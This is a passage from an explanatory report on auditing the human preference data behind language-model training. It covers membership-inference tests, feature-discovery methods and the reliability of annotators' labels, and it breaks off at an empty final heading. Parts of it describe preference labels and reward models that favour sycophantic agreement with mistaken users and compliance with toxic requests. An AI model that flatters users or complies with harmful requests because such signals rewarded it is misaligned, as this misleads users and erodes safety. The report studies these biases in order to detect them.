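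A release that seems complete can still lack some of the preference data used in training. The survey *Decoding Alignment* (2025) points out that Anthropic first trained its HH-RLHF reward models on comparisons from StackExchange, Reddit and Wikipedia, using the communities' own votes as the preference signal. HH-RLHF does not include those comparisons, so its 162,000 comparisons are only part of the preference data behind the models in Anthropic's paper.

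### What developers disclose about current models

NVIDIA's model reports are among the more informative. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) lists three sources of data for its reward model: HelpSteer3, a "commercially-friendly" subset of the LMArena votes, and a synthetic safety dataset. NVIDIA used the same mixture for *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026). It added newly collected human labels for Nemotron 3 Super, and the alignment teacher for Nemotron 3.5 also used "newly collected preference data". The public datasets may therefore represent the older models' training data better than that of the newer ones.

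The checkpoints NVIDIA published with *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) include the reward model it used for RLHF. This partly makes up for missing labels, because outsiders can give the model any two answers and see which one it scores higher, even on subjects where they have no labels. They still cannot tell from the scores which labels led to a preference, or whether people or models supplied those labels.

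Lambert observes that no open model, as of 2026, has fully open human preference data. Nemotron 3 Nano comes close, since HelpSteer3-Preference and its guidelines are public, and so are the LMArena votes. But to reproduce the human part of the model's data, a researcher would need to know exactly which votes NVIDIA considered suitable for commercial use.

Much less is public about the leading commercial models. Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues note in *When Data Is the Algorithm* (2025) that most frontier models are released without their preference pairs, often because of licensing restrictions or concerns about intellectual property. Lambert notes that the balance of human and AI labels in the latest models is also unknown. There is some indirect evidence that people remain involved, as Wang and colleagues observed in 2025 that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists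 to annotate data. But a job advertisement doesn't show how many preference labels these specialists produced, and they may have spent much of their time on other work, such as writing prompts or difficult tasks.

### Testing whether a model trained on particular pairs

When a developer discloses nothing, an outsider can try membership inference, a statistical test of whether particular examples were in a model's training data. This works because models often respond slightly differently to text they were trained on than to similar text they were not. For preference data, *Auditing Data Membership in Reinforcement Learning With Verifiable Rewards* (2025) distinguishes between pairs used to train the reward model and pairs used to train the language model itself.

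The main published test for preference pairs is PREMIA, which Feng, Kasa and colleagues (2024), in *Exposing Privacy Gaps*, developed at Amazon. It compares the model under test with a reference model, ideally the same model before preference training. For each answer in a pair, the tester divides its probability under the tested model by its probability under the reference model. The score is the chosen answer's ratio minus the rejected answer's:

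score = p_tested(chosen) / p_reference(chosen) − p_tested(rejected) / p_reference(rejected)

If preference training made the chosen answer three times as likely and the rejected answer half as likely, the score is 3 − 0.5 = 2.5. A high score suggests that the model trained on the pair, because DPO pushes the two probabilities apart. Long answers can distort the ratios, since an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of all its tokens. *Balancing Privacy, Utility, and Safety in LLM Alignment through Preference Optimization* (2026) therefore uses a variant with the average log-probability per token.

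Feng and colleagues trained several models themselves, so they knew which pairs were in each model's training set. They measured success by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen training pair scores higher than a randomly chosen pair from outside the training set. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. They trained on preference data with DPO and with RLHF using proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common reinforcement learning algorithm. One dataset contained Stack Exchange answers ranked by votes, and the other contained film reviews in which the more positive text was preferred.

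Feng and colleagues did not report how many pairs the test would wrongly flag at a given threshold, and AUROC does not give this error rate directly. The last column below is a rough estimate of it, converted from AUROC. The conversion assumes that the scores of training pairs and other pairs follow bell curves of equal width, which may not be true.

| Mistral 7B trained on | Method | AUROC | Training pairs caught if 5% of other pairs trigger a false alarm |
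|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | DPO | 0.932 | About 68% |
| Stack Exchange | PPO | 0.522 | About 6% |
| Film reviews | DPO | 0.556 | About 7% |
| Film reviews | PPO | 0.513 | About 5% |

The test works well in only one of these four settings. It fails under PPO because the language model never trains on the answers in the pairs. On Stack Exchange, the SFT model scored 0.55 before any preference training, so the score of 0.522 after PPO is not evidence that the labels were used, although they were.

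The failure with DPO on the film reviews is more surprising, and Feng and colleagues attribute it to the ease of the task. Mistral learned to tell chosen from rejected reviews with over 90% accuracy within the first fifth of a pass through the data. A model that has learned a general rule such as "prefer the positive review" treats new pairs much like the ones it trained on. The task was harder for smaller models, which were easier to test, and the smallest GPT-2 reached 0.771.

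Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains a model on checked answers, also leaves little trace of which problems were used. *From Representation to Readout* (2026) compared RLVR with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) on the same mathematics problems, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2 model. After SFT, the model's loss differed by 0.16 nats (a unit of log-probability) between problems in the training set and similar problems outside it. After RLVR, the difference was below 0.01 nats, because RLVR changed the loss by almost the same amount for both groups.

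A negative result on a current model therefore doesn't rule out that the developer used the dataset. The labels may have trained only the reward model, as HelpSteer3 did for the Nemotron models, whereas PREMIA looks for traces in the language model. The developer may have used DPO on pairs with an easily learned pattern. If the developer used only some of the dataset, the tester may have picked pairs that never entered training. The final model may also have learned from a specialist teacher trained on the pairs, without training on them itself.

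A positive result also does not prove that a model was trained on the preferences. If a developer used only the chosen answers from a public dataset for SFT, those answers would become more probable and the pairs could score highly. Using the post-SFT checkpoint as the reference would largely remove this problem, but few developers publish that checkpoint. A less exact reference can still work. When Feng and colleagues tested a 7-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model with the 3-billion-parameter version as the reference, the AUROC on Stack Exchange fell only from 0.907 to 0.882.

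The tester also needs pairs that resemble the suspected training data but that the developer certainly did not use. Without them, a high score could just mean that the model has good general judgement. Feng and colleagues could set such pairs aside because they controlled the training. Someone testing a company's model against a dataset that has been public for years usually can't be sure that any of its pairs went unused. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that no effective method exists yet for closed models, where outsiders have no access to the earlier checkpoint.

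## Describing the preferences the labels express

Nobody can read 100,000 preference pairs closely, so an analyst who wants to know what annotators favoured has to reduce the pairs to a short list of statements. Simple counting can produce some of these, such as "The longer answer wins 58% of the time." But counting only covers differences the analyst has thought of, so researchers have built methods to search for the rest.

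### Counting wins

In a hypothetical release of 10,000 pairs, annotators preferred the longer answer 58% of the time. An analyst wants to know how the annotators treated refusals.

| The two answers | Pairs | Refusal chosen |
|---|---|---|
| Neither refuses | 9,450 | – |
| Both refuse | 150 | – |
| One refuses, and it is the shorter answer | 360 | 122 |
| One refuses, and it is the longer answer | 40 | 18 |

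Only the 400 pairs in which exactly one answer refuses can show whether annotators preferred refusals. Annotators chose the refusal in 140 of them, or 35%, with a margin of error of about 5 points. Refusals are rare among both the chosen answers (2.9%) and the rejected answers (4.1%), so their rarity among the chosen answers doesn't show that annotators hardly ever wanted one.

Refusals may have lost partly because they tend to be short. In this release, the shorter answer wins 42% of the time overall, while short refusals won 34%. Length therefore explains about half of the gap between 34% and 50%, and the refusal itself probably explains the rest. The 40 long refusals would be a better test, but their 45% win rate has a margin of error of about 15 points.

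*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025) reports counts like these for 2,500 examples from Skywork, a collection of preference datasets for training reward models. When only one answer used list formatting, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time.

Sycophancy is harder to count because no simple program can detect it. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to rate, on a seven-point scale, how far each answer endorsed a claim the user had made. They rated answers from HH-RLHF, Chatbot Arena (later renamed LMArena) votes, and Community Alignment, a dataset of judgements by annotators in five countries. The last column below is calculated from the others.

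| Dataset | Chosen answer more agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Win rate of the more agreeable answer, without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 58.8% |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 58.9% |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 52.5% |

When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people chose it equally often in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. Subtracting the more agreeable answer's losses from its wins makes HH-RLHF look more sycophantic, with a gap of 10.6 points compared with 8.6 for Chatbot Arena, but only because HH-RLHF has a smaller share of ties.

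Agreement is the right response when the user is right, so Bhattacharjee and colleagues divided the claims by validity. For valid factual claims, the gap was about 14 points in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena. For invalid claims about moral or interpersonal matters, it was 23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, 3.4 in HH-RLHF, and slightly negative in Community Alignment. People's reactions to agreement with a mistaken user therefore differed greatly between datasets, despite the almost identical win rates of 59%.

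An analyst can divide the pairs by one or two features, but not by twenty, because the groups become too small. The features also tend to occur together. According to *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026), length is closely tied to sycophancy and expressed confidence, so correcting for length alone may only shift the apparent preference to one of the other two.

### Learning the features from the answers

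*What's In My Human Feedback* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method that finds the features automatically. It first turns each answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that a model assigns to a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The researchers used an OpenAI model that produces 1,536 numbers per answer. They then subtracted answer B's list from answer A's. The result represents how the two answers differ, but a person can't interpret the individual numbers.

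They then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. An autoencoder is a small network that compresses its input into a shorter list of numbers and is trained to rebuild the input from that list. In a sparse one, only a few of the numbers can be non-zero at a time. Here the list had 32 numbers, called features, and on average only four were non-zero per pair. With so few non-zero features, the network can rebuild its input well only if each feature stands for a difference that recurs across many pairs. A feature's sign shows which answer has more of it. If answer A has headings and a joke and answer B has neither, the network might give +2.1 to a feature for headings, +0.8 to a feature for humour and 0 to most of the rest.

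To name each feature, Movva and colleagues showed GPT-5 five pairs in which the feature had a large value and asked what distinguished the answers. They repeated this with other examples to get five candidate names. A smaller GPT-5 model then used each name to judge 300 new pairs, and the researchers kept the name for which the model's judgements correlated best with the feature's actual values. They dropped any feature whose correlation was not statistically significant, which left about 20 of the 32 in an average dataset. The correlation averaged 0.33, so the names describe the features only roughly. The researchers advise reading pairs with a range of values before relying on a name.

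The labels enter only at the last step, a logistic regression that estimates each feature's effect on the choice:

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(α + β × feature + γ × length difference)))

The number β measures the feature's effect, and the last term holds length constant, which the table of refusals above could do only crudely. To make the effects easier to read, the researchers replaced the feature's value with 1 if answer A had more of the feature and 0 if answer B did. They then reported how much A's predicted win rate changed when the value went from 0 to 1. Suppose α is 0.64, β is −1.28 and the answers are equally long. A's predicted win rate is 65.5% when B has more of the feature and 34.5% when A does, so the effect is −31 percentage points. An effect of −31 means that the answer with more of the feature wins about 35% of the time, not 19% (50 minus 31).

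### What a dataset can measure

Movva and colleagues distinguish between measurable and expressed preferences. A measurable preference is a feature that differs between the two answers in at least some pairs, so the labels could reveal what annotators think of it. An expressed preference is a feature that predicts which answer they chose. If a feature never differs between the answers, the labels contain no information about it, however many there are.

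Suppose a developer publishes 20,000 pairs of answers to questions about debt. The model that wrote them nearly always suggested seeing a financial adviser, so both answers do in all but 40 pairs. Over 99% of the chosen answers contain the suggestion because annotators almost never had an alternative, so this figure is not evidence that they wanted it. In the 40 pairs where only one answer has the suggestion, that answer wins 24 times. This is 60%, with a margin of error of about 15 points, so annotators may have liked the suggestion, slightly disliked it or not cared.

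What preference labels can reveal depends heavily on how the developer produced the answers, as PRISM and Community Alignment show. Annotators for both datasets had the same instruction, to start conversations about values. PRISM's answers came from 21 different models, and its features mostly concern tone and whether the model engages with a subject such as abortion at all. For Community Alignment, one model wrote four answers to each prompt under an instruction to reflect diverse values, and the features concern content, such as whether an answer emphasises tradition, luxury or the environment. PRISM offers some evidence about when people accept a refusal, but Community Alignment offers very little, because none of its 31 named features is about refusing.

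Finding the measurable preferences doesn't require labels, so a developer can check for a missing contrast before paying annotators. The check may miss rare differences because the autoencoder has only 32 features. When the researchers allowed 128 features for Community Alignment, they found 72 distinct ones, compared with 24 at the usual setting. The answers may still differ on a topic that isn't on the list, so it is worth searching the pairs for it directly.

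### Results on seven datasets

The table below shows the largest effect in each direction, in percentage points and at equal length. The Reddit dataset consists of forum comments, with users' upvotes as labels. PKU-SafeRLHF is about harmful requests, and Tülu 3's preferences come from AI feedback.

| Dataset | Raised an answer's chances most | Lowered them most |
|---|---|---|
| LMArena | Headings, lists and bold text (+19) | Refusing the request (−31) |
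| Community Alignment | Direct, practical suggestions (+36) | Prose instead of lists (−48) |
| HH-RLHF | Neutral tone without profanity (+14) | Uncertainty or deflection (−14) |
| PRISM | An informative answer instead of a refusal or brief acknowledgement (+44) | Answering only "yes" (−32) |
| Reddit | Concise, direct advice (+31) | A brief reply without substance (−12) |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | A long, reflective essay (+10) | Fulfilling a harmful request (−34) |
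| Tülu 3 | Coherent, fluent language (+43) | A short, minimal answer (−34) |

Some of these results are unsurprising, which is mildly reassuring about the method. Others help answer practical questions. In HH-RLHF, complying with a violent or illegal request lowered an answer's chances of being labeled "chosen" by 14 points, which is good evidence that "chosen" in the released files means the answer Anthropic preferred, not the more harmful one the worker clicked.

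The same feature can also have opposite effects in different datasets. Movva and colleagues had a GPT-5 model judge a fixed set of features on 10,000 pairs from each of five datasets. Flippant jokes made an answer more likely to be preferred on Reddit and LMArena but less likely in HH-RLHF. A critical stance that emphasised harms had a positive effect on Reddit and a negative one in Community Alignment. A developer who mixes such datasets may give a model contradictory signals, and an outsider who has only one of them could be wrong about whether the mixture favours a feature or disfavours it.

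Effects can also vary within a dataset. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes a method that groups pairs with similar content and tests which side the labels select in each group.

To test how complete these lists are, the researchers compared them with a reward model trained on each dataset. They used AUROC, where 0.5 is chance, to measure how well the lists and the reward models predict which answer annotators chose.

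| Dataset | Named and unnamed features | Reward model | Share of the reward model's improvement over guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena | 0.700 | 0.716 | 93% |
| PRISM | 0.671 | 0.722 | 77% |
| Community Alignment | 0.687 | 0.769 | 70% |
| Reddit | 0.717 | 0.833 | 65% |
| HH-RLHF | 0.587 | 0.789 | 30% |

A few readable features predict the LMArena votes almost as well as a reward model does, but for HH-RLHF the features miss most of what a reward model can learn from the labels. This may be partly because the method looks only at the answers. Adding information about how each answer relates to its prompt raised a similar score for HH-RLHF from 0.647 to 0.674, but made less difference on average.

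Movva and colleagues also removed questions with an objectively correct answer, such as mathematics and coding problems, because embeddings probably don't capture correctness. If annotators in a dataset mostly chose the accurate answer, an analyst using this method could miss that preference and instead report stylistic features that correlated with accuracy.

### LMArena votes as preference labels

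Visitors to LMArena, now called Arena, compare two answers and can vote for either one, a tie or "both are bad". Voting is voluntary, and *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) points out that the data therefore depend on who uses the site and who decides to vote. Visitors also apply their own standards. Unlike records in HelpSteer3-Preference, each published Arena record names both models, so an analyst can allow for differences in their overall quality.

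Arena shares only some of its votes with researchers. It has also used its votes for training, and in October 2026 it described post-training image models on 5 million of them.

A vote's meaning can depend on when someone cast it. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on pairs of models that had not changed. In 14 pairs with many votes in both years, the share of "both are bad" verdicts rose from 15.5% in 2023 to 23.3% in 2024. The increase also appeared among votes by the same person. But among votes that picked a winner, the stronger model's share stayed flat in 2024, when most of the votes were cast. An analyst can therefore pool these votes across months with some confidence, but should not treat "both are bad" as a fixed standard of quality.

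The finding about refusals comes from two releases with about 240,000 conversations before filtering. The two answers differed in refusal in 16% of the pairs. The researchers checked the pairs with the largest differences and found that one model had declined a toxic request while the other had usually complied. Voters overwhelmingly chose the model that complied. Answers that avoided sexual descriptions also lost more often, by 14 points, and this held after the researchers controlled for refusals.

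To see how these votes affect training, Movva and colleagues trained a small reward model on the data and tested it on RewardBench 2, a benchmark that requires a reward model to pick the best answer. The model was right on 8.9% of the safety questions, compared with 25% for random guessing, so it had learned to score unsafe answers higher. They then swapped the chosen and rejected answers in the 1,000 pairs where the refusal feature was strongest and trained again. Safety accuracy rose to 46.2%, and accuracy on the rest of the benchmark did not change significantly.

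This is strong evidence that the method found the pairs responsible. It is weaker evidence about a finished chatbot, since nobody trained one with the corrected reward model, which still failed more than half of the safety questions. "Unsafe" also covers a wide range of material. The researchers' examples include sexual stories, a comic script about a cartoon character's indigestion, and an interview with a plane crash survivor who has apparently eaten the other passengers. The voters had asked for this material themselves. Their votes show that they disliked being refused, but not that they had thought it over and decided models should write such things for anyone.

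### Having a language model write the principles

Another approach is to have a language model read the pairs and suggest why one answer won. *Inverse Constitutional AI* (Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues, 2024) reverses Constitutional AI, in which a model produces preference labels by following a list of written principles, or constitution. The inverse method starts with the labels and looks for a constitution that would reproduce them.

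Their algorithm shows a model one labelled pair at a time and asks for principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output". It groups similar principles and keeps one from each group. A model then applies each remaining principle to many pairs, recording whether it favours the first answer, favours the second or doesn't apply. The algorithm discards principles that disagree with the labels more often than they agree, or that apply to fewer than 10% of the pairs, and ranks the rest by number of agreements minus disagreements. Someone studying a rare but serious subject, such as self-harm, would need to lower the 10% threshold.

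To measure accuracy, the researchers gave the finished constitution to a model and had it label pairs that the algorithm had not seen. High agreement with people does not by itself show that the constitution captured their preferences, because a model such as GPT-4o already shares many of them. On AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs with human labels, GPT-4o did about equally well with and without a constitution. Findeis and colleagues therefore reversed all the labels and ran the algorithm again. GPT-4o agreed with 27% of the reversed labels without a constitution and 66% with one. A repeat with more pairs gave 34% and 61%. The principles therefore carried information about the labels, but the model using them still disagreed with more than a third of the labels.

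The researchers also tested individual principles on three datasets. Choosing the answer with a numbered list matched 73% of the labels the principle applied to in AlpacaEval, 72% in PRISM and 62% in Chatbot Arena. Choosing the answer that put neutrality ahead of information matched 58% in PRISM and 41% in Chatbot Arena, which fits the conflicts between datasets that the autoencoder method found.

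Movva and colleagues compared their autoencoder method with Inverse Constitutional AI by taking the top ten features from each on five datasets. Of the 50 autoencoder features, 43 significantly predicted the labels, compared with 28 from Inverse Constitutional AI. Inverse Constitutional AI also missed LMArena voters' dislike of refusals and their liking for Markdown formatting, and it tended to produce general principles such as answering with creativity and clarity. However, Movva and colleagues were evaluating their own method, and its advantage was not uniform. On PKU-SafeRLHF, each method had eight significant features. When the researchers put both sets into one regression, all eight from Inverse Constitutional AI remained significant, compared with four from the autoencoder method. Since each method found features the other missed, an analyst with enough time could run both.

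### Examining what a reward model learned

Both methods describe the labels, whereas *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2024) describes reward models trained on them. A reward model may have missed some of the annotators' preferences and acquired others from elsewhere. *SEAL* studied two reward models from the Open Assistant project, one trained on three other preference datasets and one trained on those three plus HH-RLHF. Any difference between the two models should mostly reflect what HH-RLHF added.

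GPT-4 Turbo marked each answer in 160,800 pairs for 19 features. HH-RLHF was meant to teach two of these, helpfulness and harmlessness. The others included eloquence, positive tone and sexual content. The researchers used regression to estimate how many points each feature added to a reward model's score when the other features stayed the same. Before the model was trained on HH-RLHF, harmlessness lowered an answer's score by 0.85 points. After training, it raised the score by 2.09 points, which under the Bradley-Terry formula would give a harmless answer an 89% chance of being preferred to an otherwise identical answer without that feature. The points added by eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81.

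Training on HH-RLHF raised the reward model's agreement with the dataset's labels from 57% to 74%. The trained model still scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of the pairs, including 8% of all pairs where it had agreed with the label before training. A list of preferences drawn from the labels can therefore describe the labels accurately and still differ from what a reward model trained on them rewards.

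When both reward models contradicted the label and GPT-4 Turbo had a preference, its preference matched the label only 34% of the time. Some of these labels may be annotators' errors, or the models may share a bias that people don't have. GPT-4 Turbo found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness in 73% of all pairs, so those two features can't explain most of the choices.

Revel and colleagues chose their features in advance, and they found that labelling models sometimes differed on which answers had those features. They also tested only one small reward model, with 435 million parameters. A larger one trained on the same labels could have learned different preferences.

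### Why a predictive feature may not be the annotator's reason

These methods find features that correlate with annotators' choices, but they cannot show why an annotator made a choice. Findeis and colleagues note that several constitutions may fit the same labels equally well.

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised sustainability did much worse than others, with an effect of −34 points. Judging from the pairs, the annotators probably disliked these answers because they strayed from the question. One user wanted ideas for a formal outfit, and the rejected answer recommended renting or buying second-hand. Another wanted help with building a website, and the rejected answer discussed web hosts that run on renewable energy. Indifference to the environment is a less likely explanation, since 75% of the annotators described their politics as centrist or left-leaning. A reward model trained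 on these pairs could still learn to give lower scores to answers that emphasise sustainability, even when the user asked about it.

Annotators' written explanations help to some extent. Some of Community Alignment's annotators gave reasons for their choices, and Movva and colleagues had a model compare 5,000 of these explanations with the features their method had found in the same pairs. At least one of the four active features matched the stated reason 60.4% of the time, compared with 33.3% for four features chosen at random from the inactive ones. A match counted even if the feature and the explanation pointed in opposite directions. People also often can't describe their own reasoning accurately.

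*Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) recorded where annotators looked as they read. In one pair of answers about flavourings for beef patties, an annotator's gaze lingered on an odd remark about mayonnaise being used as a weapon, which appeared in the chosen answer. General features such as length or directness would not capture that remark, and the long look does not show whether it amused or confused the annotator.

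Changing one feature and collecting new judgements gives better evidence. Bharadwaj and colleagues had a model rewrite answers to increase one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. People then compared 100 such pairs for each feature. On average, the features correlated slightly negatively with people's choices (−0.12) but positively with a reward model's (0.36). This suggests that people choose answers with some of these features in ordinary pairs because the features accompany something else they like, and that reward models learn to reward the features themselves. The test was small and used different prompts and annotators from the original data, so it can't establish why an annotator chose any particular label.

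An analyst should report only that annotators chose answers with a feature more often, unless there is further evidence that they wanted the feature. The distinction between choosing and wanting matters less to someone interested mainly in the trained model, since a model can learn any feature that predicts the labels, whether or not annotators thought about it.

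## Checking how reliable the labels are and whose judgements they record

A win rate describes annotators' preferences only if the labels record them accurately. Annotators sometimes misread an answer, click the wrong button, or have to choose between two answers when they have no preference. A win rate also combines everyone's judgements into one number, so if half of the annotators hold one preference and half hold the opposite, the two can cancel out.

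Random errors make a preference look weaker than it is. Suppose 80% of annotators truly prefer answer A, but a random 20% of the labels record the wrong answer. The labels for A then come from people who prefer A and whose labels are right, plus people who prefer B and whose labels are wrong:

(0.80 × 0.80) + (0.20 × 0.20) = 0.68

If 80% of people prefer response A to response B but 20% of the labels are wrong, an analyst will see A preferred in only 68% of the labels. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, those percentages correspond to score gaps of 1.39 and 0.75, so a reward model trained on these labels would learn little more than half of the true gap. An analyst who knew the error rate could recover the true percentage, since (0.68 − 0.20) / (1 − 2 × 0.20) = 0.80. But the same 68% would appear if 68% of people preferred A and no labels were wrong, or if 95% preferred A and 30% of the labels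 were wrong. *CleanRM* (2026), a method for training reward models on feedback such as clicks and likes, uses a small set of clean labels because the error rate generally can't be estimated from noisy feedback alone.

### What each check requires

| Check | What the release must contain | What a poor result may mean |
|---|---|---|
| Ask the same person twice | Annotator identifiers and repeated pairs | Carelessness, or no settled view |
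| Compare people on the same pair | Several individual judgements per pair | Errors, or real differences in taste |
| Swap the order of the answers | The order on screen, plus repeated pairs to test individuals | People favour a position |
| Break results down by group | Labels linked to annotators' backgrounds | Groups want different things |

HH-RLHF allows none of these checks because it has only one judgement per pair, and its files don't include annotator identifiers or the position of each answer. HelpSteer3-Preference includes individual scores, but NVIDIA had already filtered out the widest disagreements.

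Few published studies test whether the same person gives the same label twice, and those that do are small. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had 87 people compare answers to questions from their own ChatGPT histories. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices, and they favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. The figure was 73.9% for pairs where they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6% where they had called it "slightly better". These groups had only 46 and 29 pairs, so the difference could be chance. The researchers left the weaker preferences out when they trained and tested their reward model.

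If people have fixed preferences and make independent errors at a rate e, two labels match when both are right or both are wrong, with probability (1 − e)² + e². An error rate of 20% gives 68% agreement, so these ten people were about as reliable as the annotators in the invented example. Their true error rate may be lower, because some may have changed their minds.

### Comparing annotators with one another

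In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs. Any two of them agreed 71.4% of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8% of the pairs. Two people choosing at random would agree half the time, so researchers often report kappa, which rescales agreement so that 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Kappa here was (0.714 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.43, and was higher for law and regulation (0.50) than for the arts (0.35).

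A model could in principle predict more than 71.4% of such labels correctly, though the researchers treat that figure as a practical upper limit. For example, if everyone independently picks the better answer 80% of the time, two people agree on only 68% of pairs, but a model that always picks the better answer matches 80% of the labels.

Agreement also depends on whether annotators can declare a tie. *Diffusion Large Language Models as Judges* (2026) had five people judge the same 120 pairs. In 63% of their disagreements, one person declared a tie and the other picked a winner. When both picked a winner, they agreed well. The paper excluded a sixth annotator who agreed less with the rest. Excluding such a person raises the reported agreement, whether they were careless or had different taste.

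Showing annotators the same pair twice can help to separate inconsistency within each person from disagreement between people. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) asked people to rate how similar two answers were on a five-point scale. Some pairs were repeated after a delay with the answers in reverse order, and no repeated rating moved by more than one point. Although annotators were consistent in their own ratings, agreement between them on overall similarity was only 0.37, on a measure comparable to kappa. However, they were judging similarity rather than preference, and a one-point tolerance on a five-point scale is lenient.

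An analyst needs only the order in which the answers appeared on screen to check a whole dataset for a position effect. If the developer randomised that order, the first answer should win about half the time, and a rate of 52% over 10,000 pairs would be hard to explain by chance. A file that contains only "chosen" and "rejected" texts does not record that order.

Averages over many labels can be stable even if single labels are unreliable. *LLMAdBench* (2026), a study of advertising in chatbot answers, repeatedly split its human labels into random halves and estimated preferences from each half. The two sets of estimates matched almost perfectly, with a reliability of 0.97 or 0.98 out of 1. Splitting the data this way cannot detect a bias that annotators share, because both halves would contain it.

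### Indifference or two opposed camps

Suppose 100 annotators compare short answers with detailed ones, and a developer publishes their 2,000 labels, 1,000 of which favour the short answer. The annotators may all have been indifferent, or half may have wanted short answers and half detailed ones. Without annotator identifiers, the two situations can produce the same file.

With annotator identifiers and 20 labels from each person, it is much easier to tell indifference from a split between two camps. If everyone were indifferent, nearly all the annotators would choose the short answer between 6 and 14 times. If half preferred short answers, half preferred long ones, and people made errors 10% of the time, the first half would choose the short answer about 18 times and the second half about twice.

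A reward model trained on the pooled labels would score short and detailed answers equally whether users are indifferent between them or split into two equal camps. Equal scores are accurate for indifferent users, but with two camps they hide the fact that either answer will disappoint half the users.

Identifiers also let a developer estimate how reliable each annotator is. The statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun describes a common way to do this, which multiplies the score gap in the Bradley-Terry formula by a number k for each person:

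P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (r(A) − r(B))))

With a gap of 1, someone with a k of 2 chooses A 88% of the time, and someone with a k of 0.5 chooses it 62% of the time. The formula assumes that everyone shares the same underlying scores. A minority with the opposite taste would therefore look unreliable, and a developer who gave unreliable annotators less weight would discount that minority's preferences. Liu, Shi and Sun think the main difficulty is deciding what to estimate. Before choosing a formula, a developer has to decide whether to estimate the average preference, each group's preferences or each person's.

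### Whether the labels record preferences at all

All of this assumes that annotators have preferences to record, but *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that they often do not. The paper draws on decades of survey research, including the political scientist Philip Converse's 1964 finding that many people gave nearly random answers when asked the same political question months apart.

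One paper places responses on a range from non-attitudes, which reveal nothing about a person's values, to genuine preferences. As an illustration, it reports 44 cases in PRISM in which the same person gave identical exchanges with the same model scores at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale.

| Type of response | What it means | One person's scores for the same exchange | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
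| Non-attitude | The person has no view but answers anyway | 10, 50 and 100 for a reply to "Hello" | 25 |
| Constructed preference | The person forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model | 14 |
| Measurement artifact | The task confused the person, or they didn't read the answer | 47 and 1 for a reply that only repeated the prompt | 4 |
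| Genuine preference | The person has a real attitude, though perhaps not a settled one | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing with a political statement | 1 |

These counts don't show how common each type is, because the researchers looked only at inconsistent scores. They also classified cases partly by subject, assuming nobody could have a real preference about a greeting. But PRISM showed people several answers at a time (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024, *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*), so the same greeting may have scored 100 beside poor alternatives and 50 beside better ones. The overall rate of inconsistency is also uncertain. Ghafouri and colleagues' main table gives 20% of near-identical exchanges in PRISM, while an appendix gives 55%, at the same similarity threshold but over many more pairs.

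Ghafouri and colleagues propose four diagnostics. Repeating an item after a delay can reveal non-attitudes, and rewording it can reveal constructed preferences. Swapping the order of the answers can show that someone is settling for the first acceptable one. Comparing a person's responses to related items can show whether they hold a coherent position. None of these tests detects annotators who consistently interpret "helpful" differently, such as one who looks for information and another who looks for emotional support. To find such differences, a developer would need to interview annotators or compare how different groups respond across many items. Ghafouri and colleagues note that the more widely used datasets lack the repeated items, varied wordings or timestamps that the four tests require.

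Ghafouri and colleagues' main evidence that inconsistency matters comes from *PluriHarms* (2026), a dataset in which people in the US rated how harmful prompts were. For each annotator, they compared the spread of ratings within a theme, such as privacy, with the spread among random prompts. The more consistent half of the annotators gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher on average than the other half. They report that removing the inconsistent annotators flipped the majority judgement of harm on 18.6% of prompts.

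According to the paper's appendix, the researchers repeatedly drew five annotators and checked whether most of them rated a prompt above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, the majority changed on 17 prompts when they drew only from the consistent half, and on 11 when they drew only from the inconsistent half. The reported 18.6% seems to be the sum of the two, or 28 of about 150 prompts. If so, removing the inconsistent annotators changed the verdict on about 11%.

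The measure of inconsistency is also questionable. Someone who rates a mild request about drugs as harmless and a dangerous one as very harmful has a wide spread of ratings on that theme, so the measure could count them as inconsistent for making a sensible distinction. The result is good evidence that the choice of annotators affects the verdict, but weaker evidence that the removed ratings were noise. The annotators rated single prompts, so their ratings can't show how many preference labels are unreliable.

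Ghafouri and colleagues suggest checking each annotator's consistency by repeating 5–8% of their items, with at least 20 other items between the original and the repeat. They estimate that repeating 5% would add $250 to a $5,000 project. Their minimum of 15 to 20 repeats per person is enough to catch someone answering almost at random, but not to rank careful annotators.

### Whether noisy labels matter for training

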